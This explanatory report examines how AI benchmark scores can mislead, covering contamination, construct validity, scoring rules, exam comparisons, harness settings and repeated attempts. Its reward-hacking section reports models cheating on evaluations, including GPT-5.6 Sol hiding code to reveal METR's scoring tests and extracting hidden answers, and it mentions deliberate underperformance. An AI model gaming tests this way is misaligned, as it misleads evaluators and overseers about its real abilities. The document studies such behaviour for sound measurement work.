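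Small twins also leave a lot of statistical uncertainty. Suppose a model scores 85% on 1,000 public questions and 77% on 200 fresh ones. If we treat the questions as independent draws, the standard error of the 8-point gap is:

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000 + 0.77 × 0.23 / 200) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 points

The gap is 2.5 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 14 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 200 fresh questions.

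Unequal difficulty could produce the same gap without any contamination. Suppose the model solves 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones, and has seen none of them. If 20% of the public questions are hard, it scores 85% on them. If 36% of the fresh questions are hard, it scores 77%. A larger sample would only measure the same misleading gap more precisely. The best control is a model that cannot have seen either test, such as the two early models that Zhang and colleagues used. If it also loses 8 points, difficulty probably explains the gap.

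### Changing names and numbers

Altering an existing test, as Ullman did with his stories, takes less work than writing a new one. Changing the names or quantities in a problem is a fair check only if the altered version is no harder than the original. This check can also miss a model that has memorised a template and fills in the new numbers.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the software issues in SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions throughout each project, and rearranged and rewrote some of the code without changing what it did. The success rates of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Renaming had the largest effect of any single change. The agents also took more steps, mostly to find their way around the code.

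To check whether the changes made the issues harder, Chen and colleagues tried them on 110 issues newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 (17.27%) with or without the changes. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model solved about a quarter fewer issues with the changes. An equal drop on the newer issues would have been only four or five issues, so this control is too small to rule out that added difficulty caused some of the drop on SWE-bench Verified.

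The lost score may also have been partly deserved. Many of the benchmark's issues come from Django, a widely used web framework, and familiarity with the layout of Django's code helps an agent just as much in real work on Django. It would not help with a company's private code.

### Keeping the test private

Test makers can also keep the questions secret. GSM1k's makers withheld it at first but committed to publishing it by June 2025. They still had to send the questions to the companies whose models they tested, so they kept some finished problems in reserve in case the rest leaked.

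Private tests are expensive to write, and outsiders cannot easily check them for mistakes. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five routes to contamination, and private tests block only one of them, training on the question itself. A model may still have trained on the document behind a secret question, such as the published case report on which a medical question relies. If a question asks for a prediction, later training data may report the outcome. A question may also be new but follow a very common pattern.

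An agent may also find the answer during the test, for example on the web or in a project's version history. Whether it does depends on the agent and its access during a particular run, so the makers of a benchmark cannot rule it out in advance. Angulo and colleagues therefore want evaluators to review the record of each run and report what they did about all five routes. None of the 41 documents in their audit addressed all five, although the two people who coded them often disagreed about the details.

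### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to remove faulty tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three software experts had checked each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. SWE-bench Verified became a standard benchmark for announcing new models. But in the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's audit that month, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), examined whether the remaining failures were the models' fault.

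The auditors took 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, but that name was not in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not include. One task described a single mathematical bug, but its tests covered three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

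The 59.4% applies only to these difficult tasks, but it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If those tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, an agent without it could score at most about 84%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter, `edit_only`, that was not in the task description. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, a change that Django's public release notes describe.

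OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task over up to 15 turns. A second model judged how much they recalled. GPT-5.2 reproduced the code of one official fix from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a third task and its fix when given the task's identification number. OpenAI published these as examples and did not say how many tasks the models could recall.

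Chen and colleagues estimated how often models recall benchmark tasks by revealing each issue to a model bit by bit, without access to the code. Experts then judged whether the model's replies contained information it had not yet received. Each model showed some recall on more than 65% of tasks, and recalled parts of the fix or tests on more than 18%. The lower figure is stronger evidence, because a model that knows a project well can often guess which file needs changing. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites earlier work in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but also up to 53% of the time on projects outside it.

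Faulty tests can reject code that solves the task as described, and agents that remember the official fix are more likely to pass them. A gain among high scores could therefore come from more exposure to the benchmark rather than better programming. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less contamination, but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "Flawed".

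After Chen and colleagues disguised the projects in their audit, the four models they tested still solved between 35.6% and 66.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, whereas the best model of 2023 resolved about 2% of the original SWE-bench. The increase is so large that contamination is unlikely to account for most of it, although some memory of the fixes may have survived the disguise and the 2023 test was harder.

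## Does the score measure the ability it is named after?

A model can do well on questions it has never seen and still lack the ability a benchmark is meant to measure. A benchmark has construct validity if its score is good evidence for that ability. This depends on which tasks the makers choose, how they score the answers and what they conclude from the result.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, as an example. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning through short word problems, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches the one in the key. Its makers concluded that the results were useful for studying the informal reasoning ability of language models.

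A model can get a GSM8K problem wrong because it reasons badly, misreads the problem or makes a multiplication error. GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator to prevent such errors but did not build one into the benchmark, so a team that tests a model without a calculator may be measuring something slightly different. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics. A claim about logical reasoning in general needs more support, partly because the score does not separate reasoning from reading comprehension.

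### A review of 445 benchmarks

To find out how often benchmark makers deal with such problems, Bean and colleagues collected 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both a benchmark and language models. They used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to narrow these to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers selected 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

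Most of the articles (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most of them a reader cannot tell whether a small lead is due to chance. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark validly measured the ability.

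The choice of questions can also limit what a score means. Many researchers test models on AIME, a mathematics competition that people take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the questions came from datasets that happened to be readily available.

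These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. Usually one expert assessed each article. When two experts assessed the same 46 articles, their agreement was only moderate (0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish outside the conferences. An article that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a valid benchmark.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight parts, and applied it to GSM8K:

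| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | The makers describe it clearly, but do not measure reading and reasoning separately |
| Measure only that ability | Arithmetic slips can lower the score |
| Choose representative questions | Writers worked from varied prompts, but reworded versions of the questions would help |
| State the limits of reused data | The makers wrote the problems from scratch |
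| Prepare for contamination | It needs a reserve of unpublished questions and a hidden code for detecting leaks |
| Compare models statistically | The makers report several runs and the spread between them |
| Analyse the errors | The makers did not do this |
| Justify the claim | The makers compare it with older datasets, but should explain the link to logical reasoning |

### Separating abilities from scores

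Psychologists cannot measure a trait such as openness to experience directly, so they ask many questions and see which answers are correlated. Researchers can compare benchmark scores in the same way. Two mathematics benchmarks should rank models similarly, which psychologists call convergent validity. Each should agree less closely with a history quiz, which they call discriminant validity. If the mathematics benchmarks agree with the history quiz as closely as they agree with each other, the scores may reflect a general ability to do well on tests, and there is no evidence for a separate mathematical ability.

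In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025), a co-author of the review, tried to find such separate abilities statistically. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 open-weight models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a multiple-choice benchmark. The tasks include detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.64, partly because larger models do better at almost everything. After Kearns adjusted for size, the correlation fell to 0.48.

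Social scientists would usually analyse such data with a latent factor model, which explains many scores by a few hidden abilities:

scores = loadings × abilities + test-specific error

A loading is the strength of the link between one ability and one test. The error term covers peculiarities of a test, such as a confusing answer format. However, this statistical model does not include the size of the language models, so what appears to be an ability may just be size.

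Computer scientists have developed an alternative called observational scaling laws. The method compresses models' test scores into a few components, then uses these to predict how models will do on other tasks. It has no error term, so it can count a test's peculiarities as ability.

Kearns combined the two approaches in what the thesis calls the structured capabilities model. It keeps the error term and adds a second equation in which abilities depend partly on size:

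abilities = weights × log(number of parameters) + remainder

Kearns also transformed the scores so that they could follow an S-shaped curve as ability increases, levelling off near the score expected from guessing and near a perfect score.

In an ordinary latent factor model, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. These corresponded roughly to simple counting and parsing; reasoning steps and understanding meaning; and keeping track of a changing situation. Kearns concludes that the single large factor, which earlier researchers had called an "artificial general ability", was mostly a stand-in for the size of the AI models.

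The thesis's own results cast doubt on this explanation. A version with the S-shaped curve but without size produced almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve, more than size, seems to have broken up the large factor. Adding size improved two standard measures that balance fit against complexity, but made the fit itself slightly worse.

Kearns also hid one task at a time and predicted how the best-scoring 20% of models would do on it. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for a prediction from model size alone. The gap between the first two was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), although Kearns claims higher accuracy in the thesis's abstract. About 70% of that gap came from a single task. The structured model is a reasonable way to test whether "reasoning" is separate from general performance, but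 one multiple-choice benchmark is too little evidence that it measures the real abilities behind the scores.

### How a scoring rule can create an apparent leap

Suppose a task has ten steps, and an answer counts only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.90, independently of the others, solves the task 35% of the time (0.90¹⁰). If its accuracy per step rises to 0.99, it solves the task 90% of the time. Scoring each step separately would show a much smaller change, from an average of 9 steps out of 10 to 9.9.

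The same rule can hide earlier progress. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 0.50 to 0.70, its full-answer score rises only from 0.1% to 2.8%, though it now gets seven steps right on average instead of five. On a test of 200 such tasks, the weaker model would probably score zero.

This arithmetic is central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". Wei and colleagues used the term in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) for abilities that are absent in small models but present in large ones and that researchers could not have predicted from the small models' results. The idea worried safety researchers because a larger model might gain a dangerous ability without warning.

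Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the sudden jumps came mainly from the scoring rules. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, its chance of getting an answer of *L* tokens fully correct is about *p* to the power *L*. As models grow, *p* may rise smoothly while the score on long answers stays near zero and then climbs steeply. The formula is approximate because errors in different tokens are not independent.

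Schaeffer and his co-authors had four sizes of GPT-3 multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact-match scores on the longer answers jumped as the models grew. When the researchers scored the same answers by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance under exact match.

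They next examined published claims of emergent abilities on BIG-bench, the larger collection from which BIG-Bench Hard comes. Over 92% of the claims relied on one of two scoring rules, exact match or multiple choice. Multiple choice can produce a jump in scores because a model gets full credit if it assigns the correct option the highest probability, and none otherwise. On a question with two options, if the model's probability for the correct one rises from 49% to 51%, its score goes from 0 to 1.

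The scoring rule explains many of the claimed leaps, but some remain under gentler scoring rules. Wei and colleagues had already found three tasks on which performance rose sharply even with partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes a similar result on two broad knowledge tests. Performance began to improve only once the model's error in predicting its training text had fallen below a certain level, even when the score was the probability of the right answer. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained to do addition from different random starting points fell into separate clusters of better and worse performance, even on a continuous measure.

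Wei replied differently in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, arguing that people often need an exact match. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no more useful than a wrong answer that is further off. The ten-step system's rise from 35% to 90% is a real improvement for its users, and the scoring rule measures it correctly. But the rise does not show that an equally sudden change happened inside the model.

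Wei added that a smoother measure would be very valuable if it could predict exact-match scores, but said he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Later work has made some progress. According to Kearns, the researchers who developed observational scaling laws in 2024 used the results of weaker models to predict how stronger models would do on some of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent.

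In safety testing, a score of zero on a long task is weak evidence that a model is far from being able to do it. Testers who also report how many steps the model completed may get some warning before the full-answer score rises.

### Comparing a model with people on an exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. Half the marks come from multiple-choice questions and half from written answers. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, who ran the simulation, reported an overall score of 297 out of 400 in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*. The pass mark is between 260 and 273, depending on the state.

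The score put GPT-4 above every state's pass mark, but the "top 10%" claim also depended on who else had taken the exam. The exam's organisers do not publish percentiles, so Katz and colleagues used a chart from a recent exam. That chart was from the Illinois bar exam of February 2019, and most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. Martínez (2024), in *Re‑evaluating GPT‑4’s bar exam performance*, estimated GPT-4's percentile in other groups as well:

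| Comparison group | Overall | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The February and July figures come from Illinois's charts. For the other two groups, Martínez had to assume that scores follow a bell curve and estimate its width, so those figures are less certain. His abstract also puts the overall figure for people who passed at the 48th percentile instead of the 45th.

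In Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), Katz and Bommarito stood by GPT-4's 90th-percentile ranking. They called it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have harmed law students' learning. Neither reason addresses the objection that people who have already failed once make an easier comparison group.

Martínez also checked the score, and in his tests GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with the 75.7% that Katz and colleagues had found. He was less confident in their scores for the written answers. Their graders were lawyers, but they reported no training in marking this exam and did not use its official marking guides. They compared GPT-4's work with sample answers from people who had passed in Maryland, without knowing what marks those answers had received. They also did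 not grade blind at first.

GPT-4 is clearly better than GPT-3.5 whichever group of test-takers they are compared with, since GPT-3.5 scored at or below about the 2nd percentile overall in every group. The evidence that GPT-4 performs as well as practising lawyers is much weaker. The relevant group for that comparison is the people who passed, and against them GPT-4 did worst on the written answers, which are the part closer to legal work.

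Even an accurate percentile would be weaker evidence of legal ability for a model than for a person. The exam covers general legal principles, and its multiple-choice questions do not resemble a lawyer's daily tasks. Martínez points out that people sit it without books, whereas GPT-4 had learned from a huge amount of text and so, in effect, took it with the books open. Bubeck's warning about the coding interviews also applies, because the exam does not test other skills that lawyers need, such as dealing with clients.

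### Faulty questions and answer keys

A well-chosen test still gives misleading scores if its questions or answers are wrong. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026, when it published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks.

An automated filter picked out 286 tasks that might be faulty. AI agents then examined the code and ran the tests for each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. The auditors did not review the other 445 tasks as closely, so they may have missed some faults.

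Overly strict tests lower scores, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. Tests that check too little raise scores by accepting incomplete repairs. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher.

The same faults in a benchmark's tests can raise one model's score and lower another's. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. Twenty have tests that reject every solution, ten have tests that accept anything, and the other 70 are sound. A model that can solve 20% of the tasks passes 14 of the sound ones and all ten of the lax ones, so it scores 24%. A model that can solve 90% passes 63 sound tasks and the ten lax ones, so it scores 73%. The faults raise the weaker model's score by 4 points and lower the stronger model's by 17, which shrinks the gap between them from 70 points to 49.

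On SWE-bench Pro, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI believes, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 70%, so at least ten percentage points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. The models may have passed lax tests, guessed unstated requirements or remembered the official solutions. The score therefore can't be corrected by assuming that models fail every broken task.

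Mathematics benchmarks have similar flaws. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics. If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer gets no credit, and an incorrect answer gets credit only if it matches the key. Wrong answer keys therefore mostly lower scores, especially for the models that solve the most problems. When scores rise from the old version to the corrected one, part of the rise may come from the corrections, so comparing two models fairly requires testing them on the same version.

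## How much of a result is due to the test conditions?

Even on the same version of a sound test, two scores may not be comparable, because a score also depends on how the testers ran each model. Before they compare two results, researchers check at least six conditions:

| Condition | How two runs of the same test can differ |
|---|---|
| Harness | One keeps the model's earlier reasoning, while the other deletes it after every step |
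| Tools | Only one allows the model to write and run code |
| Attempts | One counts the first attempt, while the other counts the best of four |
| Computing budget | One gives the model far more time to reason |
| Human help | In one, a person rescues a stuck agent or writes hints into the harness |
| Scoring | One counts a solution that breaks the rules as a failure, while the other counts it as a success |

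Testers seldom change only one test condition at a time, but the robotics group Robocurve came close. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a test in which one of OpenAI's Astra models directed robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, the arms succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, in a median time of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then gave the model new controls that let it adjust movement speed and send several commands at once. The arms succeeded in all 10 attempts, in a median of 4 minutes, and the average cost of running the model fell from $164.34 to $12.72 per attempt. Robocurve allowed the same number of calls to the model in both cases. If the controls made no difference, a gap this wide in success rates would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

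### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The same day, the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark, published that score and a second one of 62.7% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out by trying things. The score for each level is calculated by dividing a human baseline number of actions by the number the AI system took, then squaring the result. A system that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

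ARC Prize ran Astra on two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can write notes to itself and carry them forward, but it has to decide what to put in them. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and it summarises the older parts of a long conversation, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers:

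| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Gap in points | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
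| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings, so they do not isolate the effect of the harness. When the setting is the same, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort. According to its testing policy, ARC Prize uses a single run, so nobody knows how much these scores would vary by chance. Chance may be why Astra scored lower on the Standard harness with low effort than with none. But it cannot plausibly explain why the Provider Adapter score is at least 35.9 points higher than the Standard score at all six settings.

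OpenAI had already argued for its own settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% on the benchmark. OpenAI's staff read the records of its games and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. On the 25 public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text.

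OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and customers use them that way in ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. A test that deletes this reasoning is therefore an unrealistic measure of what the product can do.

The case for the Standard harness is that people who build a harness can put their own intelligence into it. Before the benchmark's release, ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on other games. One of these harnesses raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game, but on another the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The harness evidently contained a strategy that suited the first game.

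The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that OpenAI did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that all customers can use through its API, the interface through which outside developers run its models. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when each company uses different settings, but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs are clear.

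Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the Provider Adapter as closed to rival developers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call. Under Chollet's rule, TNW's point matters more because those features contain nothing specific to the games.

The Standard score is thus better for comparing models from different companies under identical conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. The Provider Adapter score better measures how well Astra can play with the memory its developer intended it to have. ARC Prize now reports both scores and does not claim that either shows Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and closed goals.

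The most widely shared comparison, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, mixes two test setups. As TNW notes in correcting its own coverage, Astra's score comes from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%. The closest comparison for Astra's 99.9% is the 38.3% Sol scored with OpenAI's settings, but that score is for the public games, while ARC Prize tested Astra on games it keeps private. Astra is far better than Sol at these games on either comparison, but its lead is much smaller than 92 points.

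It is less certain that Sol outranks Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI reported 38.3% for Sol, and Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the official test, but the two results came from different harnesses and different sets of games. ARC Prize also ran Opus 5 at only one effort level, which its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributes to a short testing window.

NVIDIA later put Opus 5 inside its own agent system, AVO, which adds a lasting memory and a supervisor that redirects the agent when it gets stuck. AVO completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%. NVIDIA warns that the increase from 30% does not measure AVO's contribution, because the reasoning setting and the rest of the evaluation also changed.

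Tools raise a similar problem. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. The people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

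### More computing power, more attempts

Testers can also raise a score by spending more on each task. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 82.8% on 400 public puzzles from the first ARC-AGI benchmark, at a cost of $6,677. Willison noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that a second configuration scored 91.5% but used roughly 172 times as much computing power. A rival that scored 85% on the smaller budget might have been the better model. ARC Prize's policy now caps a run at $10,000, though every Astra run in the table above cost more than that.

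Repeated attempts have a larger effect than most people expect. A system that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

A system with a 10% chance of success on each independent try has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 tries. A company that can keep trying can therefore film a success even if its system usually fails.

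A system that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, while one that succeeds 90% of the time is almost certain to. If the company shows only its best attempt out of ten, a successful video is about 1.5 times as likely from the better system (1 / 0.65), so it hardly distinguishes the two. If the company had committed to showing its first attempt, a success would be nine times as likely from the better system (0.9 / 0.1).

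Benchmark scores can also benefit from repeated attempts. For example, Willison reports that Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a compiled program does. If the attempts were independent and the tasks equally hard, a model that succeeded on only 70% of single attempts would get that score (1 − 0.3⁴). That is still a strong result, but a customer who runs the model once should expect a success rate closer to 70%.

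Repeated attempts at the same task are often not independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More tries could hardly raise the share of tasks it solves above two thirds, because it would keep failing the same ones. If its tries were independent, with an average success rate of about half, ten of them would almost guarantee a success on any task. Readers can only tell how much repetition helps if evaluators publish results for each task over several runs.

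Demonstrations can also hide test conditions besides the number of attempts. In December 2023, Google published a video in which its Gemini model seemed to chat with a person in real time about drawings and objects on a table. Google later confirmed that it had prompted the model with still images and written text. In a note under the video, Google said it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. Viewers could not see that a person had helped the model by choosing which moments to show it and providing text.

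In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer, with a video of Devin doing a paid job from the freelance site Upwork. The software developer Carl Brown examined the video and found that Devin had not delivered what the client had asked for. Some of the errors it fixed were in code it had written itself. The problem here was the scoring, because Cognition had counted different work as success. Devin and Gemini may still have been impressive for their time, but viewers could not judge that from the videos.

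### Looking for reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, attributes it to the use of stand-ins for what people want, such as passing a set of tests as a stand-in for working code. Training that rewards the stand-in also rewards any shortcut that satisfies it.

Evaluators look for reward hacking in the record of each run, which contains the agent's actions, its output and sometimes its written reasoning. For METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers manually reviewed runs of OpenAI's o3 with unusually high scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. This catches the cheating that distorts results most but can miss cheating that produces an ordinary score. METR now also uses keyword searches and language models to flag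 suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores.

How often a model cheats can depend on its instructions. A participant in a one-week project organised by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, gave o3 a task from RE-Bench and found reward hacking in all ten runs. Telling o3 more clearly that it must train a model and must not copy the reference model did not help. Adding a line that threatened disqualification for cheating reduced the number to three in ten. The project was small and used a language model as the judge, but it suggests that two laboratories could get different scores from the same model because only one included a warning.

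### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The result depended mainly on how METR (2026) treated cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, a measure on which GPT-4 had scored 3.5 minutes. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same type of harness. On some tasks, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to score it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

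METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the runs with cheating as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours. The interval for that last estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, because discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, a later Anthropic model.

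How evaluators count cheating can greatly change an agent's success rate. Suppose an agent tries ten tasks, solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluators discard the tasks it cheated on, and 80% if cheating counts as success.

The right figure depends on what the agent would have done if it could not cheat. Counting every cheating run as a failure may make the estimate too low, since the agent might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting them all as successes may make it too high. Discarding the runs would be fair if cheating were unrelated to difficulty, but Rogero reports that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. If so, the discarded tasks are probably harder than the rest, and leaving them out makes the agent look better than it is.

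METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and it also regards its tasks as unreliable for values as high as 270 hours. It still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. That is a reasonable basis for a rough judgement, though some of the evidence came from the company whose model METR was evaluating.

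### When a test misses an ability

Test conditions can also make a score too low, as with Sol's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Elicitation means using prompts, tools and computing budget to get a model to perform as well as it can on a test. If evaluators do it badly, they may wrongly report that a model cannot do something.

A failed test is usually weaker evidence than a passed one, because a model can have the ability and still fail due to a broken tool, a small budget, lost memory, a refusal or deliberate underperformance. Once evaluators have ruled out contamination and cheating, a pass has few explanations other than ability.

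As an example with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. With weak elicitation, a model that has the ability passes the test 60% of the time, and one that lacks it passes 2% of the time. A pass then raises the observer's estimate to 97%, but a failure lowers it only to 29%. If better elicitation raised the capable model's pass rate to 95%, a failure would lower the estimate to 5%.

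Run records do not always reveal why a model failed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined why GPT-5.5 could barely play the games. It found that the model often named the right idea but kept returning to other possibilities, and concluded that the model had trouble condensing its observations into a theory. OpenAI's staff saw similar confusion in Sol and traced much of it to the harness. A model that loses its reasoning after each move would probably keep reopening settled questions. OpenAI stood to benefit from that explanation and was studying a different model, but the Astra results support it. With low reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5% on one harness and 98.0% on the other.

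METR first tries a new model on a small development set of tasks, where it chooses a suitable harness and fixes spurious failures, such as those caused by an unfamiliar interface. It then measures performance on a separate, larger set, so that its adjustments are not simply fitted to the tasks it scores. It runs every task six times and afterwards checks whether the model had enough tokens. If many runs ended because the tokens ran out, the failures would be weak evidence of what the model could do with more.

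A model's safeguards can also affect tests of whether it is dangerous. A model that refuses to attack a computer network fails the test, but someone who gets around the refusal may find that the model can do it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore tested OpenAI models without the cyber safeguards of the public versions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

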